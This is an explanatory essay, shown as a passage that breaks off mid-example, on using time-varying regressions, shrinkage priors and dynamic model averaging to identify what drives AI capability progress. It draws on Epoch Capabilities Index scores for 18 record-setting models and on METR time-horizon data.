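# Identifying what drives AI capability progress when the drivers' effects change over time

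## The question, the candidate drivers and the data

AI systems become more capable as their developers improve or expand several inputs at once: the computing power used in training (training compute), algorithms, data, a later stage of training by reinforcement learning, the computing power a finished model uses to answer, and, lately, the help that AI systems give AI researchers. Forecasters and policymakers want to know how much each input matters. Each input's effect appears to change over time, and a regression fitted to the whole past averages over these changes and can credit the wrong input. Statisticians and economists who have faced this problem in other fields mainly use regressions whose coefficients can differ from one period to the next, and averages over many regressions, weighted by how well each has forecast recently.

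AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time that several of its possible drivers changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 386,000 a year later, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).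 The trend in scores alone cannot separate these possible explanations for the acceleration.

### Drivers and regimes

A driver is an input whose change alters the rate of AI progress. The simplest bookkeeping looks like this:

pace of progress = (effect of input 1 × growth of input 1) + (effect of input 2 × growth of input 2) + … + an unexplained remainder

Progress can therefore speed up because an input starts to grow faster while its effect stays the same, or because the input grows as before while each increase raises capability more. For example, if training compute really grew at a steady rate through 2024, it could explain the acceleration only if its effect increased.

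A predictive driver improves forecasts, but it may not be a causal driver, which would change the outcome if someone altered it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Frontier scores rose faster over the same period. A regression of the pace of progress on the growth of chip sales would thus return a negative coefficient, which might forecast well for a while. It would not show that selling fewer chips makes models better, because chips bought in 2023 kept working for years and developers were changing how they used them. A forecaster can use such a coefficient for as long as the pattern lasts, but a government considering a cap on training compute needs the causal effect.

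A regime is a period in which the drivers' effects stay roughly constant. One regime can change into another gradually or suddenly. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to the best score. If it adds only nine points the next year and eight the year after, the effect drifts. If the gain instead falls from ten points to six in the month a new training method arrives, and then stays at six, the relationship has a structural break, a date at which the coefficients change abruptly. Drift and breaks look much alike when there are few observations. When an effect drifts, the method should discount old data gradually, but after a break the older data may be of little use.

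### The candidate drivers and how well anyone can measure them

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the best documented of the candidate drivers. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. The rest comes from more chips and better chips. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff say that training-compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, which are the models that set capability records. The figure for a final training run also leaves out the experiments that preceded it, which took most of OpenAI's research and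 development compute in 2024.

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Analysts infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to reach an older model's performance, so it is the gain that growth in training compute does not account for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an estimate from 2024 of about threefold a year and add that the underlying studies cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years that range runs from 16-fold to almost 1,300-fold. They offer GPT-5 as an example: OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks. A residual of this kind also collects whatever the analyst forgot to measure, including cleaner data and reinforcement learning. (How large a share belongs to compute and how large a share to algorithms is a dispute of its own.)

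Data can be measured by the size of the training set, which Bengio and colleagues estimate grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. They also estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text and that training sets are approaching this limit, so developers are turning to images, video and model-generated text. Size is a poor guide to quality, because a token count treats a checked mathematical proof and a duplicated web page alike.

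Reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder still to track. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. *Trends in AI* lists no growth rate for it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the recent speed-up in AI progress mainly to reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow from a small base. Without a public spending series, outsiders can check whether the pace changes as predicted, but not whether reinforcement learning is the reason.

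The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the base of its earlier model V3, which allows a rare paired comparison. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Even this comparison does not isolate one input, because R1 also writes far longer answers and so uses more compute at run time.

Run-time compute (also called inference compute) is the easiest driver to vary on purpose, because anyone with access can run the same model with a larger or smaller allowance. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended thinking and at 142.5 with an allowance of 32,000 tokens for it. Those 4.4 points equal nearly four months of frontier progress at the recent pace. Run-time compute is harder to measure across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI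 split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, but the serving half rises when more people ask questions as well as when each answer takes longer. A model also gains from a longer allowance largely because reinforcement learning trained it to use one, and an equation that gives each input a separate effect leaves out this interaction.

The last driver, AI help with AI research, has no agreed unit. Hours saved, code written and experiments run are possible units, but none of them measures research progress. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues had gathered by early 2026 was mixed. On a benchmark of research engineering, AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour tasks. A study of experienced programmers found that AI tools slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them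 up. Newer systems have since replaced those tested in both cases. AI help also affects other drivers. If AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, a regression that includes both AI help and algorithmic progress will split one effect between the two.

Most of these inputs have grown roughly exponentially over the same period. On a logarithmic scale they are nearly straight lines, so almost any one of them can serve as a proxy for the rest. Statisticians call this collinearity, and it makes the inputs' effects hard to separate. We can learn much about those effects only from periods when one input's growth rate changes and the others' do not, and the history of AI has few such periods.

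### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores at either extreme don't separate stronger models from weaker ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which links benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. For instance, GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems and 1% on a mock competition paper. GPT-5, in its medium setting, scored 87% on the same competition paper and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-4 links the first two tests and GPT-5 links the last two, so all three can be placed on one scale of difficulty.

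Formally, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b a slope that is steep when the benchmark's questions are of similar difficulty, and σ the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all three sets of numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Neither release dates nor training compute enter the calculation. For present purposes this is a real merit: any relation between the index and compute is a finding, because nobody built it in. The current version uses 41 benchmarks and Bayesian estimation.

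The equation does not determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if every slope is multiplied by some number and every capability and difficulty is divided by it, or if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty. Two points therefore have to be fixed by convention, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A pace of 15 points a year thus means three quarters of the distance between those two models each year. The logistic curve is also a convention. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in almost the same order but stretch or shrink the gaps between them, and any claim of acceleration depends on the size of those gaps.

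A single score per model also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that requires reading images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four separate scores: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. A driver that improves coding but not vision will look strong or weak in the single index depending on how many coding benchmarks the index includes.

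The relevant series for studying drivers is the frontier, which consists of the models that had the highest score on the day of their release. There were 18 such models from March 2023 to June 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates with 90% intervals.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
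| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed by convention |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by convention |
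| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Eighteen data points are very few for six candidate drivers, and they hold less information than 18 independent measurements would. Only five of them predate the reasoning models. Two steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, account for more than a third of the total 36-point rise. Fifteen steps start from a model whose score has an uncertainty interval, and in ten of them the next model's score falls inside that interval. This comparison slightly overstates the uncertainty, because errors partly cancel between models that took the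 same tests.

The frontier also poses problems because it is a running maximum. It can never fall, so each value depends on the one before it. It also favours overestimates, since among several models of about equal strength, the one with the largest upward error sets the record. Neighbouring record-holders often share a developer and much of their design, and OpenAI released 13 of the 18. Resampling the series every month would give about 40 rows but add no information. Which model holds the record can also depend on the edition of the index. An earlier version put Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, and the later one puts it slightly below.

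### The time horizon

The second outcome series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The suite that Bengio and colleagues describe had about 170 tasks in software and research engineering, from fixes that take minutes to features that take days. On that suite, the longest horizon grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025. At an 80% success rate, the 2025 figure was closer to half an hour, so the level depends heavily on the threshold. METR has since added longer tasks and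 removed flawed ones in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1.

The unit is easier to grasp than an ECI point, but the series contains no more data. When Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's, only about two dozen models had both, and only some of those had set records. The uncertainty intervals are much wider for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks long enough for them to fail. The tasks also lack the incomplete information and shared resources of ordinary software work.

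Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The agreement supports the order in which the models are ranked, but it is weaker evidence about the timing of an acceleration, because both series rest largely on the same models and an industry shift towards training on code and mathematics would raise both.

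### Earlier work on the question

Researchers asked for this kind of analysis before most of the data existed. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up a research agenda from a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see a summary of everyone's answers before rating them. They invited 32 experts; 15 took part, and 12 rated the resulting questions from 1 to 5. The agenda included which indicators are most useful, how to judge the signal in each, and how to model AI progress, including progress that comes in jumps. The experts rated the search for useful indicators 4.1 for importance. They rated "How can we model AI progress?" 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility. Both ratings were just below average, but with only eight or nine answers per question, such small differences don't mean much.

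The agenda proposed a small experiment to forecast results on a language benchmark from the size of the largest model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset. It suggested simulation methods for modelling jumps, and noted that few people had tried to model AI progress. Its examples of indicators were compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance, but not reinforcement learning after pre-training or run-time compute. A regression specified in 2020 would have lacked these two leading candidate drivers for 2024, so a useful method has to allow new predictors to be added as well as coefficients to change.

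We found no study that applies dynamic model averaging or a time-varying coefficient model to data on AI capabilities or AI risks, though one may exist. The closest work is Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which fits several candidate curves to four capability measures and compares how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. The curves describe how scores change over time and do not include compute, data or the other drivers as predictors, so the analysis can estimate when the pace of progress changed but not which driver changed it.

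## Regressions whose coefficients change over time

An ordinary regression gives each predictor one coefficient for the whole sample. A time-varying coefficient model gives each predictor a separate coefficient at every date and specifies how far that coefficient is likely to move from one date to the next. Economists have used such models for more than half a century (Hardy and Korobilis, *Learning from crises*, 2025), mostly to study inflation, output and interest rates over periods when policy and the economy changed.

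### The two equations

Koop and Korobilis (2018), in *Bayesian dynamic variable selection in high dimensions*, write the model as an outcome equation and a coefficient equation:

y_t = x_1,t × β_1,t + … + x_p,t × β_p,t + ε_t

β_j,t = β_j,t−1 + η_j,t

The subscript t indexes the dates and j indexes the p predictors. The outcome y_t could be the rate at which the best ECI score is rising. Predictor x_j,t could be the growth of training compute at date t, and β_j,t is then the effect of that growth on the outcome at that date. The term ε_t is noise with mean zero and variance σ², which includes measurement error and anything else that affects the outcome but is not among the predictors. The term η_j,t is the change in coefficient j from one date to the next, with mean zero and variance w_j. Statisticians call the two equations a state-space model, because the second describes a hidden state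 (the coefficients) and the first describes how the observed outcome depends on it.

The second equation is a random walk, so the best guess for the next coefficient is the current one, and the uncertainty grows with every step. If w_j is zero, the coefficient never moves and the model is an ordinary regression. Hardy and Korobilis quote the economist Christopher Sims as saying that he and Robert Litterman tried versions in which coefficients could fall back towards a fixed value, and that the version that worked best was always close to a random walk.

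Koop and Korobilis also assume that the coefficients change independently of each other. They concede that this may look unrealistic, but estimating the correlations between the changes can add more uncertainty than it removes. The assumption is doubtful for AI, since a new training method may well change the effects of compute, data and run-time compute together.

### One update by hand

The Kalman filter estimates the coefficients by working through the data one observation at a time. At each date it predicts the outcome from the current coefficients, compares the prediction with the observed value, and moves the coefficients by a fraction of the error. This fraction is the gain.

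Take a model with a single coefficient, the slope of the frontier trend, and a predictor that always equals 1. An analyst estimates the slope at 8 points a year, with a variance of 4. The next observation implies 15 points a year, with a noise variance of 16. Leaving drift aside for the moment, the update is

gain = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2

new slope = 8 + 0.2 × (15 − 8) = 9.4

new variance = (1 − 0.2) × 4 = 3.2

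The estimate moves only a fifth of the way to the observation because the observation has four times the variance of the earlier estimate. The estimate's variance also falls, so the next surprise will get less weight. A starting variance of 4 carries the same information as four observations with a variance of 16 each, so without drift the gains are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on, and the seventeenth is below 0.05. Even if every observation from now on were exactly 15, the estimate would reach only 13.7 after 17 of them.

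The random walk prevents this by adding the drift variance w_j before each update, but someone then has to choose or estimate w_j for every coefficient. A forgetting factor is a shortcut. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, a review of methods for keeping medical prediction models up to date, describes the device: before the new observation arrives, the analyst divides the variance by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, the same example gives

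variance before the update = 4 / 0.8 = 5

gain = 5 / (5 + 16) = 0.24

new slope = 8 + 0.24 × (15 − 8) = 9.7

new variance = (1 − 0.24) × 5 = 3.8

Adding a drift variance of 1 would have had the same effect here. Over many updates, the division makes old observations lose weight geometrically. With λ = 0.8, an observation from three steps back counts for about half as much as the newest one. The gain settles at 1 − λ, or 0.2, instead of shrinking towards zero.

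The choice of forgetting factor is a tradeoff between how quickly the estimate adapts and how stable it is. The table shows this tradeoff for the same noise variance of 16, once the gain has settled. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate around a constant true slope.

| Forgetting factor | Gain | Share of a lasting jump absorbed after three observations | Error when the slope is constant (points a year) |
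|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 27% | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 49% | 1.3 |

At 0.8, the estimate makes up half of a real jump within three observations, but it is also off by more than a point nearly half the time when there has been no jump. At 0.99, the oldest of only 17 observations still has 85% of the weight of the newest, so the result is close to an ordinary regression.

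The noise variance matters just as much, because a surprising observation may mean that the slope has changed or only that the data have become noisier. Had the noise variance been 36 instead of 16, the gain without forgetting would have been 0.1 and the new slope 8.7. Koop and Korobilis therefore let the noise variance change over time too, and apply a separate discount factor to it. This factor controls how fast the estimated noise variance changes, and does not directly affect how fast old data lose their weight in estimating the coefficients. They give 0.8 to 0.99 as the usual range and choose 0.8 for American macroeconomic data, where they expect volatility to change abruptly. For the ECI, the published uncertainty intervals give an analyst some information about the noise from outside the regression.

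With several predictors, the filter divides each error among them. Suppose training compute and spending on reinforcement learning both grow by one unit, and the analyst puts the effect of each at 4 points, with a variance of 4. Together they predict 8, and the observed value is again 15. Each gain is 4 / (4 + 4 + 16), or about 0.17, so each effect rises by 1.2 points. If the analyst is instead surer about compute, with a variance of 2, and less sure about reinforcement learning, with a variance of 6, the same observation raises the effect of compute by 0.6 points and that of reinforcement learning by 1.8. This difference comes entirely from the analyst's prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data. If the two inputs keep growing in step, no later observation will correct how the filter splits the error between them. Letting coefficients change over time does not remove collinearity, and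 it can hide the problem by producing coefficient paths that look like real changes in the effects.

The filter estimates each date's coefficients using only the data up to that date, as forecasting requires. Someone who asks in 2026 what drove progress in 2024 can also use the later data. A second pass, called a smoother, works backward from the last date and uses the later data to revise each estimate. Smoothing makes estimates of a drifting coefficient more precise. But if the coefficient changes suddenly, a random-walk smoother spreads the change over the dates before and after the break, so an effect can seem to start rising months before its cause appeared.

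### Breaks, recurring regimes and observed signals

*Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020) notes that the random-walk specification assumes coefficients evolve slowly. In monthly American data from 1985 to 2023, Hardy and Korobilis found that their random-walk intercepts adjusted late during the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and the pandemic of 2020, and understated the size of the shifts. In calm years, some of the intercepts moved for no visible economic reason. In models with many coefficients, by contrast, they found that the prior restrained movement so strongly that most coefficients barely changed.

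A break model keeps the coefficients constant between a small number of dates and estimates a new set after each date. It would fit well if the first reasoning models had abruptly changed the effects of the other inputs in September 2024. It handles gradual change badly, because it can only approximate it with a series of jumps whose dates are meaningless. Each segment also needs enough data to estimate its own coefficients. The record-holders before o1-mini give only four steps, which cannot determine five separate effects even if the date of the break is undisputed.

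In a regime-switching model, the coefficients jump between a few fixed sets of values with estimated probabilities. This works for business cycles, where each new recession adds to what economists know about recessions. It does poorly when a new regime is unlike any in the sample, which seems more likely for AI, where no earlier regime is known to have returned. Even if the old pace returned, as the LessWrong essay on METR's time horizons predicts, the old coefficients might not, because reinforcement learning, once a negligible input, would by then be a large one.

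Hardy and Korobilis propose a fourth option, the adaptively-varying parameter model, in which variables that anyone can observe move the coefficients. They replace the random step with a measured one:

β_t = β_t−1 + γ × Z_t−1

Here Z is an observed signal, such as an index of financial uncertainty, and γ is how much one unit of the signal shifts the coefficient. Adding up the steps gives β_t = β_0 + γ × (Z_1 + … + Z_t−1), where β_0 is a baseline. Substituting this into the outcome equation gives an ordinary regression in which the accumulated signal multiplies each predictor, and it needs no Kalman filter. With several signals, each has its own γ, and a prior pulls the γ of useless signals towards zero.

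The idea suits the interaction between reinforcement learning and run-time compute well. An analyst could use growth in reinforcement learning as the signal that changes the coefficient on run-time compute, but developers don't publish the spending figures this would require.

This model is weak when coefficients change in a way that none of the signals picks up. Hardy and Korobilis simulated regressions with four predictors whose coefficients followed switching regimes and thresholds. With 50 observations and signals that were pure noise, the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was 10 to 48% larger than with a random walk. With 40 signals that carried information about the timing of the changes, it was 26 to 63% smaller than with a random walk. A second simulation added a jump lasting six observations to slowly moving coefficients. In that simulation, even the noise signals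 did at least as well as the random walk, and the informative signals did better than the noise signals.

These gains depend on signals that show when the changes happened, though not how large they were. An analyst could easily build such a signal for the 2024 acceleration with a variable that goes from 0 to 1 when o1-preview appears, but would know to do so only because the acceleration had already happened. The break in the model would then only reproduce the date the analyst had supplied. A signal is more convincing if someone chose it before seeing the outcome, or if it measures a quantity that changes gradually, such as spending.

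### Shrinkage and selection at each date

All of these models are too flexible for most datasets to constrain. Shrinkage limits this flexibility by pulling each estimate towards a default value, so that only strong evidence moves the estimate away. The default can be zero, which amounts to dropping the predictor, or the coefficient's previous value, which keeps the effect constant. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) points out that zero is a natural default for cross-sectional data but often a poor one for time series, where neighbouring dates are a better guide. Both defaults suit some AI drivers. It is implausible that training compute had no effect in 2023, so its effect should default to the previous value. Zero is a reasonable default for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks before 2024.

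The older way to shrink coefficients towards zero is to choose the predictors once for the whole sample. *Dynamic sparsity on dynamic regression models* (2020) describes the standard tool, the spike-and-slab prior. Each predictor has one switch, which keeps the same setting at every date. When the switch is off, the coefficient comes from the spike, a narrow distribution around zero. When it is on, the coefficient comes from the slab, a wide distribution that barely constrains the estimate.

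Suppose an input had no effect in the first half of the sample and an effect of 6 in the second. With a constant coefficient, a method that selects predictors once for the whole sample would estimate an effect of about 3 throughout, which is wrong at every date. If the coefficient can drift, the method still keeps the input in the model for the first half, where its coefficient can only pick up noise. Bernardi, Bianchi and Bianco (*Dynamic variable selection in high-dimensional predictive regressions*, 2023) warn that irrelevant predictors accumulate noise in this way as a time-varying model moves forward, which makes forecasts worse.

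Koop and Korobilis give every predictor a separate switch at each date. They set the spike's variance to one ten-thousandth of the slab's, so if the slab has a standard deviation of 5, the spike has one of 0.05. The switch and the random walk together determine the coefficient's expected value. Suppose yesterday's coefficient was 6 and the drift variance is 1. If the switch is on, the expected coefficient today is 5.8. If it is off, the expected coefficient is 0.015, which effectively removes the predictor from the regression.

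The method gives each predictor an inclusion probability at each date, which is the probability, given the data, that the switch is on. This probability starts at one half and can change sharply with the estimated coefficient. With the slab's standard deviation held at 5, an estimated coefficient of 0.1 gives an inclusion probability of 7%, and an estimate of 0.2 gives 97%. The threshold between low and high probabilities depends largely on the width of the spike, which the analyst chose. The formula also ignores the estimated coefficient's margin of error. In a short series, an inclusion probability near 100% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

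Other versions differ mainly in how the switches behave over time. Koop and Korobilis give them a prior that is independent across dates, so a predictor can enter for a single period. Bernardi and colleagues let the inclusion probability drift slowly, so a predictor that mattered last quarter probably matters in this one. In their study of American inflation, real consumer spending helped predict core inflation one quarter ahead only for a short time in 2021, when the government was spending heavily. A regression that selected its predictors once for the whole sample would have had to include consumer spending for decades or omit it in 2021. *Dynamic Variable Selection with Spike-and-Slab Process Priors* (2017) allows coefficients to change smoothly over time and to be zero in some periods. Kowal, Matteson and Ruppert (2018), in *Dynamic Shrinkage Processes*, object that this method gives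 only point estimates and treats the noise variance as known. Both are serious drawbacks when the main question is how much we can conclude from the data.

Kowal and colleagues shrink the changes in each coefficient instead of the coefficient itself. Their prior limits the size of each change by multiplying three scales: one for the whole model, one for the predictor, and one for the predictor at that date. Most earlier shrinkage priors lacked the third scale, so they applied the same amount of shrinkage to a predictor in calm periods and in upheavals.

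In a simple case with a noise variance of 1, the estimate keeps the fraction v / (1 + v) of an apparent change, where v is the variance that the prior allows at that date. If v is 0.1, an apparent change of 3 shrinks to about 0.3. If v is 100, it shrinks only to 2.97. The prior puts most of its weight on these two extremes, almost complete shrinkage and almost none. The value of v also tends to persist from one date to the next, so calm periods tend to follow calm periods, and a large change makes another more likely soon after.

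One specification can therefore cover both drift and breaks. *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal ARMA Models* (2026) uses the same prior for seasonal data because it allows parameters to stay almost unchanged for long periods and then jump, or change quickly for a while. Analysts can fit such regressions with the R package *dsp* (2026). Kowal and colleagues applied the method to ten years of weekly stock returns and found that the overall market was the only one of six risk factors that mattered in both manufacturing and healthcare. Two others, investment and momentum, mattered in manufacturing for brief periods.

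They had 522 weeks of data. The prior allows a change when the change is large relative to the noise, and the jump from 8 to 15 points in the earlier example is only 1.75 times the standard deviation of the noise. One such observation would probably barely change the slope. Changing it much would take several in a row, and a short series may end before then.

Most of these regressions also include an intercept that can change over time. According to *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, leaving out a minor predictor then does little harm, because the intercept can pick up its effect. This helps with forecasting, but it can mislead anyone trying to explain AI progress, since the intercept can absorb the whole acceleration of 2024 and leave every named driver's coefficient unchanged. Whatever the intercept absorbs is still unexplained, and a good overall fit doesn't show how much of that fit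 is due to the intercept.

### What 17 observations can support

The 18 record-holding models in the ECI series give 17 steps from one record to the next. A regression on five drivers, with a separate coefficient for each driver at every step, has 85 coefficients to estimate, or 102 if the intercept also changes. If the set of included drivers can also change, there are 32 possible sets at each step and about 4 × 10²⁵ possible sequences of sets across all 17 steps.

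It is impossible to estimate 85 unconstrained coefficients from 17 data points. The random walk makes estimation possible by limiting how much each coefficient can differ from its neighbours in time, and the strength of that limit largely determines the estimates. *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* shows that the random-walk model is algebraically the same as a ridge regression. An ordinary ridge regression accepts a slightly worse fit in return for smaller coefficients, while this one penalises changes in the coefficients. In the simplest version, a single number sets the penalty. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows that with a penalty near zero, the model fits every observation perfectly and attributes all the noise to changing coefficients; in one worked example the R² is 0.995. With a very large penalty, the coefficients are constant. Because the fit keeps improving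 as the penalty falls, it can't be used to choose the penalty.

The frontier slope illustrates the size of this effect. The 17 observations give 16 transitions, so the standard deviation of a random walk's total movement is four times that of a single step. If the analyst sets the single-step figure at 0.5 points a year, the standard deviation of the total movement is 2. A rise from 8 to 15 is then 3.5 standard deviations out, and the model will tend to attribute it to noise. If the analyst sets the single-step figure at 2, the total figure is 8, and the same rise is unremarkable. Both settings sound reasonable, so an honest analysis would have to report the coefficient paths under each.

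Cross-validation is the usual way to choose the penalty from the data. It hides some observations, fits the model to the rest with each candidate penalty, and keeps the penalty that best predicts the hidden ones. This works well in a long series, but in the frontier series the choice would probably depend on how well each penalty predicted the two large steps to o1-mini and o1.

The dates are also unevenly spaced. Eleven months passed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while some later records lasted about a month. A forgetting factor applied once per observation would discount older data equally across both gaps, although far more could have changed in eleven months. Kowal and colleagues handle uneven spacing by treating empty dates as missing values, which is valid if the gaps arise at random. Gaps between records don't, because a month is empty when no new model beat the record, and that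 is information about the pace of progress.

Koop and Korobilis report accurate estimates in simulations with more predictors than observations. This doesn't resolve the worry about short data, because they generated the predictors independently of one another and gave only four of them any effect. Shrinkage towards zero works well in that setting because most predictors should be dropped. Koop and Korobilis note that in some economic problems many predictors may matter a little. The AI drivers are few, most of them probably matter, and they have grown together. When two drivers carry nearly the same information, a selection prior tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data or the prior can change which one it keeps.

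## Dynamic model averaging

Dynamic model averaging (DMA) is a method for forecasting when nobody knows which predictors belong in the regression at each date. Koop and Korobilis let predictors enter and leave a single regression. In DMA the analyst runs a separate regression for every possible set of predictors and averages their forecasts, with more weight on the regressions that have forecast well recently. The coefficients within each regression can also change over time.

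Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced dynamic model averaging in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (2010) to predict the thickness of metal strip as it left a rolling mill. The gauge measured each piece about a metre past the rollers, too late to correct it. They had several plausible regressions, some based on the physics of the mill, but knew little about how the best one would change along the strip. They assumed only that the coefficients drift gradually and that the best regression changes infrequently.

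DMA extends Bayesian model averaging, an older, static method that weights each regression by the probability that it is the right one given the data, and assumes that the right one never changes. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) gives an example of how much the choice of regression can matter. Durlauf and colleagues used 20 specifications to estimate whether capital punishment deters murder, and their estimates of the net lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. Reporting the margin of error from only one specification would have badly understated the uncertainty.

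### The algorithm

1. List the regressions. Each candidate predictor is either in or out, so five predictors give 2⁵ = 32 regressions, from one with only an intercept to one with all five predictors. Each starts with a weight of 1/32.
2. Run a Kalman filter with a forgetting factor for each regression. It produces a forecast of the next observation and a standard deviation for that forecast, which covers both the noise and the uncertainty about the coefficients.
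3. Flatten the weights. Raise each one to the power α, a second forgetting factor that is usually just below 1, and divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.
4. Average the 32 forecasts, using the flattened weights.
5. When the new observation arrives, multiply each flattened weight by that regression's predictive density, the probability density it gave in advance to the value that was then observed. Divide by the total again, update the coefficients, and return to step 3.

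Flattening moves all the weights slightly towards equality, to allow for the chance that the best regression has changed since the last observation. A full treatment of 32 regressions would require 1,024 probabilities, one for moving from each regression to every regression, including itself. It would also have to track every possible sequence of regressions over time. Raftery and colleagues replace this with the single number α and update each filter as if its regression had been the right one all along. The drawback is that if a regression became the right one only in 2024, its coefficients still depend partly on earlier data, which came from a different relationship.

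Setting some coefficients to zero in a single large regression would fit badly with the assumption that coefficients drift gradually. Suppose compute and reinforcement learning grow in step and each has a coefficient of 4. If reinforcement learning drops out of the equation, the coefficient on compute has to jump to about 8 to give the same forecasts. DMA avoids this jump because it includes a separate regression with compute alone, whose coefficient has been near 8 from the start, so only the weights on the regressions need to change.

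The predictive density also penalises unnecessary predictors. A regression with more coefficients usually has more uncertainty about them, so its forecasts are more spread out. If two forecasts are both centred on the observed value, one with a standard deviation of 4 and the other with 5, their densities at that value are 0.100 and 0.080. The more precise regression's weight therefore rises by 25% relative to the other's. An extra predictor has to improve the forecasts enough to offset the uncertainty it adds.

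*Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (Catania and Nonejad, 2016) lists what an analyst can read from the output besides the average forecast. Dynamic model selection (DMS) uses only the forecast from the highest-weighted regression at each date. A predictor's inclusion probability at a given date is the total weight of all the regressions that contain it.

### A worked example

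Suppose one regression predicts the pace of frontier progress from the growth of training compute, and another predicts it from the growth of reinforcement learning. The compute regression has a weight of 0.80 and the reinforcement-learning regression 0.20. With α = 0.95, flattening gives

0.80^0.95 = 0.809 and 0.20^0.95 = 0.217

0.809 / (0.809 + 0.217) = 0.789 for compute

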